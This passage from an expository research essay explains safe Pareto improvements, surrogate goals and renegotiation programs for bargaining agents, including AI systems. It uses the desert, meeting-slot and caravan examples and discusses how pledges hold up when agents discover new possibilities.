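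The closest evidence on how models respond to new considerations concerns political opinions. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models reversed their stated position on a claim when given arguments against it. But a model that states an opinion hasn't asked anyone to rely on it, so these reversals are weak evidence of whether a model would break a promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that models have no means of keeping, which fail even if the model never reconsiders them.

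None of these studies tests what happens when an agent commits sincerely and then learns of a possibility it had overlooked. An experimenter could test this by having agents announce a policy for responding to threats, then telling half of them about a type of threatener their instructions had left out. The experimenter would then compare how often each half kept to the policy. For surrogate goals, the experimenter could instead tell half of the agents, after they had made the pledge, that burning money doesn't harm their user.

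## Bargaining guarantees and how far they cover ideas not yet conceived

Suppose an agent pledges to treat burned money as a real harm, then later realizes that burning it hurts nobody. The agent can more easily decide whether to drop the pledge if it knows that the pledge can never leave it worse off. Safe Pareto improvements, which generalize surrogate goals, provide this kind of guarantee. If the guarantee extends to ways of bargaining that nobody has thought of yet, an agent can keep having new ideas about its counterparts without regretting its pledge.

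DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a formal definition. Each agent hands its bargaining over to a program, which reads the other agents' programs and then acts. Let *p* be the set of programs the agents would originally have used, and let U(*i*, *p*) be agent *i*'s payoff when those programs run. A transformation *f* replaces every program in *p* with a modified one. It is a safe Pareto improvement on a class *P* of original programs if

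U(*i*, *f*(*p*)) ≥ U(*i*, *p*) for every agent *i* and every *p* in *P*,

and if at least one agent does strictly better for some *p* in *P*. The definition contains no probabilities. An agent can therefore rely on it without knowing which programs the others would have used, and without having thought of each of them, as long as they all belong to the class.

### Two countries and a desert

The idea first appeared in a model of delegation. In the main example of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. If both have armies or neither does, the payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia are as follows.

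| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −5, −5 with armies; 1, 1 without | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Both countries arm, because whatever the other does, a country does better by arming and refraining than by choosing either unarmed option.

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts whose judgement it trusts but can't predict. It can give the commission public and binding instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both parliaments tell their commissions to send no army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as though it were worth −5 to each country. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. But if those demands clash, each country actually gets 1 rather than −5.

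Suppose each commission would demand the desert with probability 1/6, which makes demanding and refraining equally good for it. Under the usual instructions, the countries go to war one time in 36 and average 0.83 each. Under the new ones, they average 1. If each commission demanded the desert half the time, the countries would average −0.5 under the usual instructions and 1 under the new ones. The parliaments gain from the new instructions in both cases, so they don't need to know how aggressive their commissions are.

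The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of their moves. The second is that removing an option doesn't change their choices if another option is better whatever the other side does. The unarmed moves in the original game are options of this kind.

The instructions also have to be conditional. If Bobbesia disarmed unconditionally, Aliceland could send its army and get 5. So each parliament tells its commission to play the new game only if the other parliament has given matching instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Neither parliament can then gain by changing its instructions while the other's stay the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the same method works for any safe Pareto improvement in their model, provided that the usual way of playing gives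 each side at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

Finding such an improvement can be hard, though. Under only the two assumptions above, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large game. It becomes easy if the players can invent new moves and attach any achievable payoffs to them. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only after the event, and also find both easy and hard cases.

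### A program that renegotiates

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments can't or won't put probabilities on what their commissions will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider agents that do assign such probabilities and choose the program with the highest expected payoff. These agents can still end up in conflict, because their beliefs may be wrong.

In their example, Alice and Bob use AI assistant programs to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 gives Alice 3 and Bob 1, Slot 2 gives Alice 1 and Bob 3, and Slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. Suppose Alice thinks Bob's program probably picks Slot 2 unless it faces a program that always picks Slot 1, in which case it accepts Slot 1. Her best program then always picks Slot 1. If Bob has the corresponding belief about her program, his always picks Slot 2 and they never meet.

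A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the agent would otherwise have used, and a rule that replaces outcomes with better ones. The rule may never name an outcome that leaves anyone worse off than the one it replaces. Alice's program works as follows:

1. It checks whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
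3. It applies Alice's rule and Bob's rule to that outcome and compares the results.
4. If both rules name the same replacement, it plays Alice's part in the replacement.
5. If they name different ones, it plays Alice's part in the default outcome.
6. If Bob's program failed the check in step 1, it simply runs Alice's default program against it.

Suppose each default program chooses its owner's favourite slot, and both rules replace any missed meeting with Slot 3. The programs predict that the defaults would choose different slots, find that the rules agree, and choose Slot 3. Alice and Bob each get 1 instead of 0. Any rule of this kind gives a safe Pareto improvement when everyone uses it, because the programs depart from the default outcome only for one that is at least as good for everyone.

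Alice won't necessarily want to use such a program on her own initiative, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that she will if she is certain nobody will punish her for it. This means that a program that doesn't end up renegotiating with hers treats hers exactly as it would have treated her default. Adding the rule then changes nothing if Bob doesn't renegotiate or if his rule names a different replacement. If his rule names the same one, she does at least as well as before. The proof also assumes that she chooses to renegotiate when it makes no difference to her expected payoff.

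### No worse than giving in

Alice and Bob still have to name the same replacement. Bob might prefer to replace missed meetings with Slot 2, or with a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 that would be worth 2 to each. If they insist on different replacements, they miss each other anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this as the problem of selecting among safe Pareto improvements.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program submit a list of acceptable replacement outcomes. If the lists overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no agent could improve on without hurting another. The agents don't need to bargain over the selection rule, because an agent that dislikes it can shorten its list to get the same result as under another rule.

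If Alice has listed only Slot 1, she can safely add Slot 3. If Bob's list contains both slots, the selection rule will choose Slot 1, which is better for her than Slot 3 and no worse for him. If his list contains Slot 3 but not Slot 1, she gets 1 instead of 0. Adding the coin toss could leave her worse off, because if Bob's list contains both Slot 1 and the coin toss, the rule might choose the coin toss, and she would get 2 instead of 3.

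This reasoning leads to a minimum payoff for each agent, called the Pareto meet minimum, which is the least the agent could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no alternative is better for one agent without being worse for another. Alice's minimum is the 1 she would get by giving in to Slot 2, and Bob's is the 1 he would get by giving in to Slot 1. Each agent adds to its list every outcome that gives it at least its own minimum and raises the other agent's payoff no higher than the other's minimum. Alice adds outcomes in which Bob gets exactly 1, and Bob adds outcomes in which Alice gets exactly 1. The lists overlap at Slot 3, where neither agent does worse than by giving in fully.

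Alice's additions must depend on Bob's program. Suppose that, against one version of his program, her old list would lead to an even chance of Slot 1 or no meeting, which is worth 1.5 to her and 0.5 to him. If she added Slot 3 against every version, the selection rule might choose it here and leave her with 1. So against this version she adds only outcomes that give her at least 1.5 and him exactly 1. The selection rule must also leave nobody worse off when the added outcomes are ones everyone likes at least as well as the old choice.

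DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their method guarantees nothing beyond this minimum, even if the programs renegotiate for many rounds and have to make some progress in each. If Alice expects Bob to hold out until the last round and then offer her nearly everything, her best plan is to give up as little as possible in every round. If Bob expects the same of her, they finish only slightly above the minimum.

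The value of the guaranteed minimum depends on the game. In Chicken, conceding fully means swerving, so if both drivers use the method, each is sure of at least −1 instead of the −10 from a crash. But when Alice and her counterpart were dividing $10, of which she could use only $6, she would get nothing whether she conceded fully or they failed to agree, so the guarantee would be worth nothing to her. Her counterpart would be sure of at least the $4 that Alice could not use.

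### An offer that invites harder bargaining

The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its research agenda, says that the program with lists needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The meeting example shows how. Suppose Bob can either accept Slot 1, which gives him 1, or hold out for Slot 2. If he holds out, Alice gives in with probability *y*, and otherwise they don't meet. Holding out is worth 3*y* to him, so he does it only if *y* is above one third. If Alice's program will fall back on Slot 3 whenever they would have missed each other, holding out is worth

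3*y* + 1 × (1 − *y*) = 1 + 2*y*,

which is more than 1 whenever there is any chance that she will give in. Bob now always holds out. Alice gets 1 from him, where she would have got 3 if *y* was below one third and she had offered no fallback.

The fallback's guarantee would also ruin a threat in Chicken. A normal driver gets −1 if he swerves, so if the fallback guarantees him −1 when he dares, he loses nothing by daring.

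Under the proposed repair, Alice offers the fallback only to a counterpart who doesn't bargain harder because of it. A driver who dared only because he expected the fallback wouldn't qualify, so he would again face a crash. The repair's proponents think it is likely to work but had not confirmed this formally when the center published its agenda. The repair also requires Alice to verify what Bob's program would have done if hers had been different, which is harder than verifying what it does. The center wants to know whether surrogate goals could avoid this requirement, since a counterpart might only have to verify that an agent has the new goal.

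### Better than which alternative?

Oesterheld has pointed out what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for these methods. An improvement that beats the default may not beat everything else an agent could do. Aliceland does better under the new instructions than by leaving its commission to play as usual, but it might do better still by publicly ordering its commission to demand the desert with an army, if Bobbesia would respond by refraining. Aliceland therefore needs a reason to compare the new instructions only with the default.

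Renegotiation programs partly close the gap, because Alice can use any program as her default. If she thinks a very aggressive program is best, she can make it the default of a renegotiation program and keep its demands. The argument that adding a rule can't hurt her then applies to the aggressive program too, though it still depends on nobody punishing her for adding the rule. Alternatively, the agent could adopt a surrogate goal before it considers any other commitments.

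Vojtěch Kovařík, who formally examined surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements, objects that agents would have to behave as though neither had been invented. He imagines that after the agents have chosen their policies, a fairy nobody had suspected of existing appears and offers a contract that replaces their worst outcomes with better ones. They should all sign it, but if they had known she was coming, they might have chosen more aggressive policies.

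In his example, bandits demand a share of a caravan's goods. The caravan has pledged to respond to unarmed demands as it would to armed ones, so most bandits leave their weapons at home. The caravan gets 4 if it gives in to unarmed bandits and 9 if it resists them. Against armed bandits, it gets 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting. If a share *e* of the bandits still carry weapons, a merchant does better by sending caravans that always resist when

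9(1 − *e*) − 2*e* > 4(1 − *e*) + 3*e*, or *e* < 1/2.

Once most bandits have disarmed, merchants have a reason to tell their caravans to resist everyone. Merchants who would rather not do this may lose business to those who do. If the bandits can foresee the change, they keep their weapons.

One reply was that the pledge should also cover how often the caravan resists. The merchant would work out the best policy for a world with only armed demands, and follow it against unarmed bandits too. Kovařík accepted that bandits could safely disarm when dealing with such a merchant, but he didn't see how a person or an institution could make that commitment. A world without unarmed demands might have had such a different history that nobody could say what the merchant would have done in it. He thought very capable AI systems might be able to make the commitment.

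Oesterheld answered that some situations make the condition easier to meet. Two people in a dispute could send lawyers and contract to pay them according to the payoffs of the substitute game. The lawyers would have a strong incentive to treat a harmless clash as a serious one, even if their clients begged them never to give in. The clients might be tempted to hire more aggressive lawyers, but they could agree to use their usual ones. Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realize.

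He also raised the possibility that an agent would refuse a good contract to look tough and get a better one next time. This seems likely where the same agents meet repeatedly and are unsure of each other's preferences. Oesterheld's answer to the problem of selecting among improvements was that in some games, every improvement that can't be improved further makes the worst outcome much less bad. The choice among them then matters less, though the agents may still disagree about it.

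### Two tests for inflated demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two tests that a counterpart worried about inflated demands could use to recognize them. An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the improvement. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

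An agent can pass the first test and fail the second, as the desert example shows. Suppose Aliceland expects both parliaments to adopt the new instructions, so it appoints an aggressive commission, one that always demands the desert. Bobbesia's commission still demands it one time in six. Without the new instructions, Aliceland would average 0.83 with either an aggressive or a moderate commission, so it would have no reason to prefer the aggressive one. Under the new instructions, Aliceland averages 1.83 with the aggressive commission, and Bobbesia averages 0.17.

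Aliceland's commission satisfies participation independence because it demands the desert whether or not Bobbesia takes part. Given that commission, Bobbesia is no worse off taking part than staying out. But Aliceland chose the commission only because it expected Bobbesia to take part, so the commission fails foreknowledge independence. Bobbesia would have averaged 0.83 if nobody had thought of the new instructions. If Bobbesia refuses to take part after Aliceland has chosen this commission, the countries go to war one time in six instead of one in 36.

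The center finds the case for participation independence simple, since it ensures that joining doesn't weaken a counterpart's bargaining position. It is less sure why foreknowledge independence should be necessary, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage of foreknowledge independence is that an agent that satisfies it doesn't make conflict more likely with counterparts who refuse to join. Participation independence is enough to make joining worthwhile for Bobbesia once the commissions are in place. Before that, Bobbesia has to worry about which commission Aliceland will appoint.

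### New ideas about how a counterpart bargains

These arguments address whether an agent will join an improvement, but not what it does if it thinks of something new after joining. The following analysis applies the researchers' definitions to that question and is not part of their work. It assumes an open-minded agent, which keeps a pledge unless it judges, using its revised prior, that another policy would have been better at time 0.

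Suppose Alice holds out for Slot 1 by default, but adds a clause under which she will accept Slot 3 if she and Bob would otherwise not meet and his program has the same clause. Her results depend on the kind of program Bob has.

| Bob's program | Alice's result without the clause | Her result with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Slot 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Holds out for Slot 2 and has no clause | 0 | 0 |
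| Holds out for Slot 2 and has the same clause | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts Slot 1, but holds out for Slot 2 against any program with a clause | 3 | 0 |

Against every program in the table except the last, which punishes her for the clause, the clause either helps her or makes no difference. If she rules out punishment, her expected payoff with the clause is therefore at least as high as without it, whatever probabilities she assigns to the other programs. She might later conceive of a new kind of counterpart, who chooses slots by an unfamiliar principle of fairness. As long as he doesn't punish the clause, it does no harm against him either. She may not know how likely he is, but no probability she could assign him would give her a reason to drop the clause.

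To believe that Alice will keep the clause, Bob needs to know that she judges her policy from time 0 and understands why the clause can't hurt her. He doesn't have to guess her revised prior, as a normal driver did before he could tell whether to believe her threat in Chicken. Alice has an incentive to keep the clause under every prior she might come to hold over counterparts in the class, so she needs no bond, deadline or promise to stop thinking. The incentive is strict if she gives nonzero probability to meeting a counterpart with the same clause whose default would miss hers.

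In the meeting example, the clause is also easy to keep. If Bob is going to Slot 3, Alice gets 1 by going there too and 0 by going anywhere else, so even an agent that reconsidered everything at that point would follow it. Aliceland's commitment is harder to keep, because if Bobbesia has no army, Aliceland can get 5 by sending its own, instead of the 1 it gets from an unarmed clash. An open-minded Aliceland keeps to its instructions because Bobbesia, which can read them, would have armed if the instructions had allowed Aliceland to send its army. If Aliceland decided afresh at the last moment, Bobbesia would need a binding contract.

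The breadth of the class determines how much security the pledge offers. DiGiovanni and colleagues allow any program that is sure to finish running against every permitted program, so their class contains countless bargaining strategies that nobody has thought of. Oesterheld and Conitzer's class is narrower and contains only commissions that treat unarmed demands exactly as they would have treated armed ones. Suppose Aliceland discovers that Bobbesia's commission would demand the desert half the time if no soldiers were at risk, instead of one time in six. Aliceland would then average 0.67, less than its default of 0.83. Although this discovery is about how the counterpart bargains, it gives Aliceland a reason to reopen the pledge because this narrower class excludes such a commission.

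Even a very broad class protects only the clause, so Alice may still revise her default. If a new idea leads her to hold out more stubbornly for Slot 1, Bob can rely on the clause but not on her old demands. He may also suspect that the clause made her more stubborn, since her announcement of harder demands would look the same to him whether she had made a real discovery or was taking advantage of the protection.

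### New threats and outcomes

The guarantee applies to the outcomes of a particular game, valued in a particular way. If Alice thinks of an outcome that the game left out, she may find that a replacement she had agreed to is no improvement. Suppose she realizes that a competitor could overhear a meeting at Slot 3, which would reduce her payoff by *L*. If her revised prior probability of this is *b*, Slot 3 is worth 1 − *bL* to her, compared with 0 for no meeting. She would drop the clause if *b* were above 1/*L*, which is 0.2 for a loss of 5. Her revised prior matters, as it did in Chicken, and Bob has to estimate it.

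Alice could make the clause more robust by having it require whatever replacement leaves both her and Bob at least as well off by everything they know at the time, instead of specifying Slot 3. If she then thinks of the competitor, her rule no longer selects Slot 3. If Bob hasn't thought of him, his rule still does, so the rules disagree and both programs return to their defaults. Alice loses the protection, but she ends up no worse off than if she had never added the clause. But Bob may find it harder to check what she has agreed to under the looser wording.

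A surrogate goal has a similar gap. Suppose Alice has pledged to treat threats to make a platinum sphere as seriously as threats to her life, and Bob then thinks of threatening to publish her private letters. The pledge doesn't cover letters, so she responds as she would have without it. She can try to extend the pledge to the new threat, but the new threat gives her no reason to withdraw the original pledge.

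Some discoveries about outcomes even count in favour of a pledge. If an agent learns that burning money hurts nobody, it has learned that its surrogate goal works as intended, because threats carried out against that goal will do no real damage. The agent might now be tempted to refuse the next demand, but it already had that temptation when it chose its policy at time 0, so the discovery is no reason to refuse.

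### New ideas about the pledge itself

The last row of the table describes a counterpart who would have accepted Slot 1 but holds out against anyone with a clause. If Alice had never imagined such a person, the idea can make her regret the clause. Let *r* be her revised prior probability for punishers of this kind, and *m* her probability of meeting someone who has the same clause and would otherwise have missed her. The clause loses her 3 with each punisher and gains her 1 with each of the others, so she should drop it if

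3*r* > *m*, or *r* > *m*/3.

If she expects to use the clause in 30 per cent of her meetings, she should drop it once she thinks more than 10 per cent of counterparts are punishers.

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume there are no punishers. There is some reason to, since a punisher facing an Alice who always holds out for Slot 1 gets 0 when he could have had 1 by accepting. But he may hope that his reputation will discourage clauses in future, or he may dislike people who bargain in this way. An agent that assumed there were no punishers because it had never met one would be in the same position as the Alice who knew only normal drivers.

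For surrogate goals, the corresponding danger is someone who would never threaten a life but is quite willing to make platinum spheres. In the earlier example, the surrogate goal saved Alice 20 on average when she faced an ordinary threatener. The new type wouldn't have threatened her at all without it. He now demands 30 and gets it 80 per cent of the time, which costs her 24. If a fraction *s* of the people who would threaten the sphere are of this type, she should give up the surrogate goal when

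24*s* > 20(1 − *s*), or *s* > 5/11,

which is about 45 per cent. A counterpart who wants to know whether her pledge will last therefore has to ask how common she would think such people were.

Ordinary counterparts have little reason to provoke this kind of discovery. In Chicken, a normal driver gained by making Alice think of crazy drivers, because she then let him win. But if Bob persuades Alice to drop her clause, she still holds out for Slot 1, and he loses his own protection against a missed meeting. A threatener who prefers the surrogate threat because it takes fewer resources to carry out would also lose by talking her out of it. Those who could gain are outsiders who profit from a conflict between the two, and counterparts who expect her to demand less once she has no protection. Alice has most reason to be suspicious when one of them brings her the idea.

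### Pledging before it is too late

An agent can also make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements before it has thought of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this lock-out. It thinks advanced AI systems will probably use such improvements without special help, but it isn't sure enough of this to ignore the risk, given how destructive a conflict between those systems could be.

In one of the center's examples, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify the other's commitment, both may commit before they find out that their demands are incompatible. Each could instead commit to withdraw its demand if it discovers a clash, but the other might exploit this by demanding more, so each might prefer a demand it could not withdraw.

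The center distinguishes losing the ability to use an improvement from losing the incentive to use it. As an example of lost ability, it imagines cautious developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could prevent this by adding an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask.

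Incentives may depend on the order in which agents commit. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents choose their programs without seeing each other's choices. Unpublished work at the center suggests that their main argument doesn't need this assumption, but the center wants to check this more carefully. An agent that announces its program first might influence its counterpart's choice. If this makes improvements harder to agree on, an agent could lose its chance at them by moving second. If foreknowledge independence matters, agents also need to be careful about setting their demands after planning for protection.

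Late discovery can be an advantage here, because an agent that set its demands before it had thought of safe Pareto improvements can't have inflated them in the expectation of being protected. This is the situation in Kovařík's story, where the fairy arrives unannounced. If the agent can prove when it fixed its demands, for example with a dated public record, its counterpart has good reason to accept a clause that leaves those demands unchanged. This works only once, since the agent will expect such protection the next time it sets its demands.

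Whether the agent can add the clause depends on how it treats new ideas. A closed-minded agent whose policy doesn't provide for such clauses will keep fighting conflicts that both sides could have avoided. An open-minded agent can add the clause, but its counterpart may wonder what else it will revise. An agent could avoid both problems by accepting only revisions that are safe Pareto improvements on its current policy. Under this rule, if Alice planned always to dare and then thought of crazy drivers, she would not switch to swerving, because that would leave her worse off against normal drivers. Her threat would stay as firm as a closed-minded agent's, but she would also crash into crazy drivers just as often, unless they were willing to renegotiate. She would still have to withhold the fallback from drivers who dared only because they expected it.

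The center plans to test whether current language models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and whether they reason correctly about these improvements once someone explains them. It also hopes to write a checklist of warning signs for developers and AI systems to consult before they commit. It acknowledges that these interventions could backfire, for instance by making AI systems delay commitments that would have supported an improvement.
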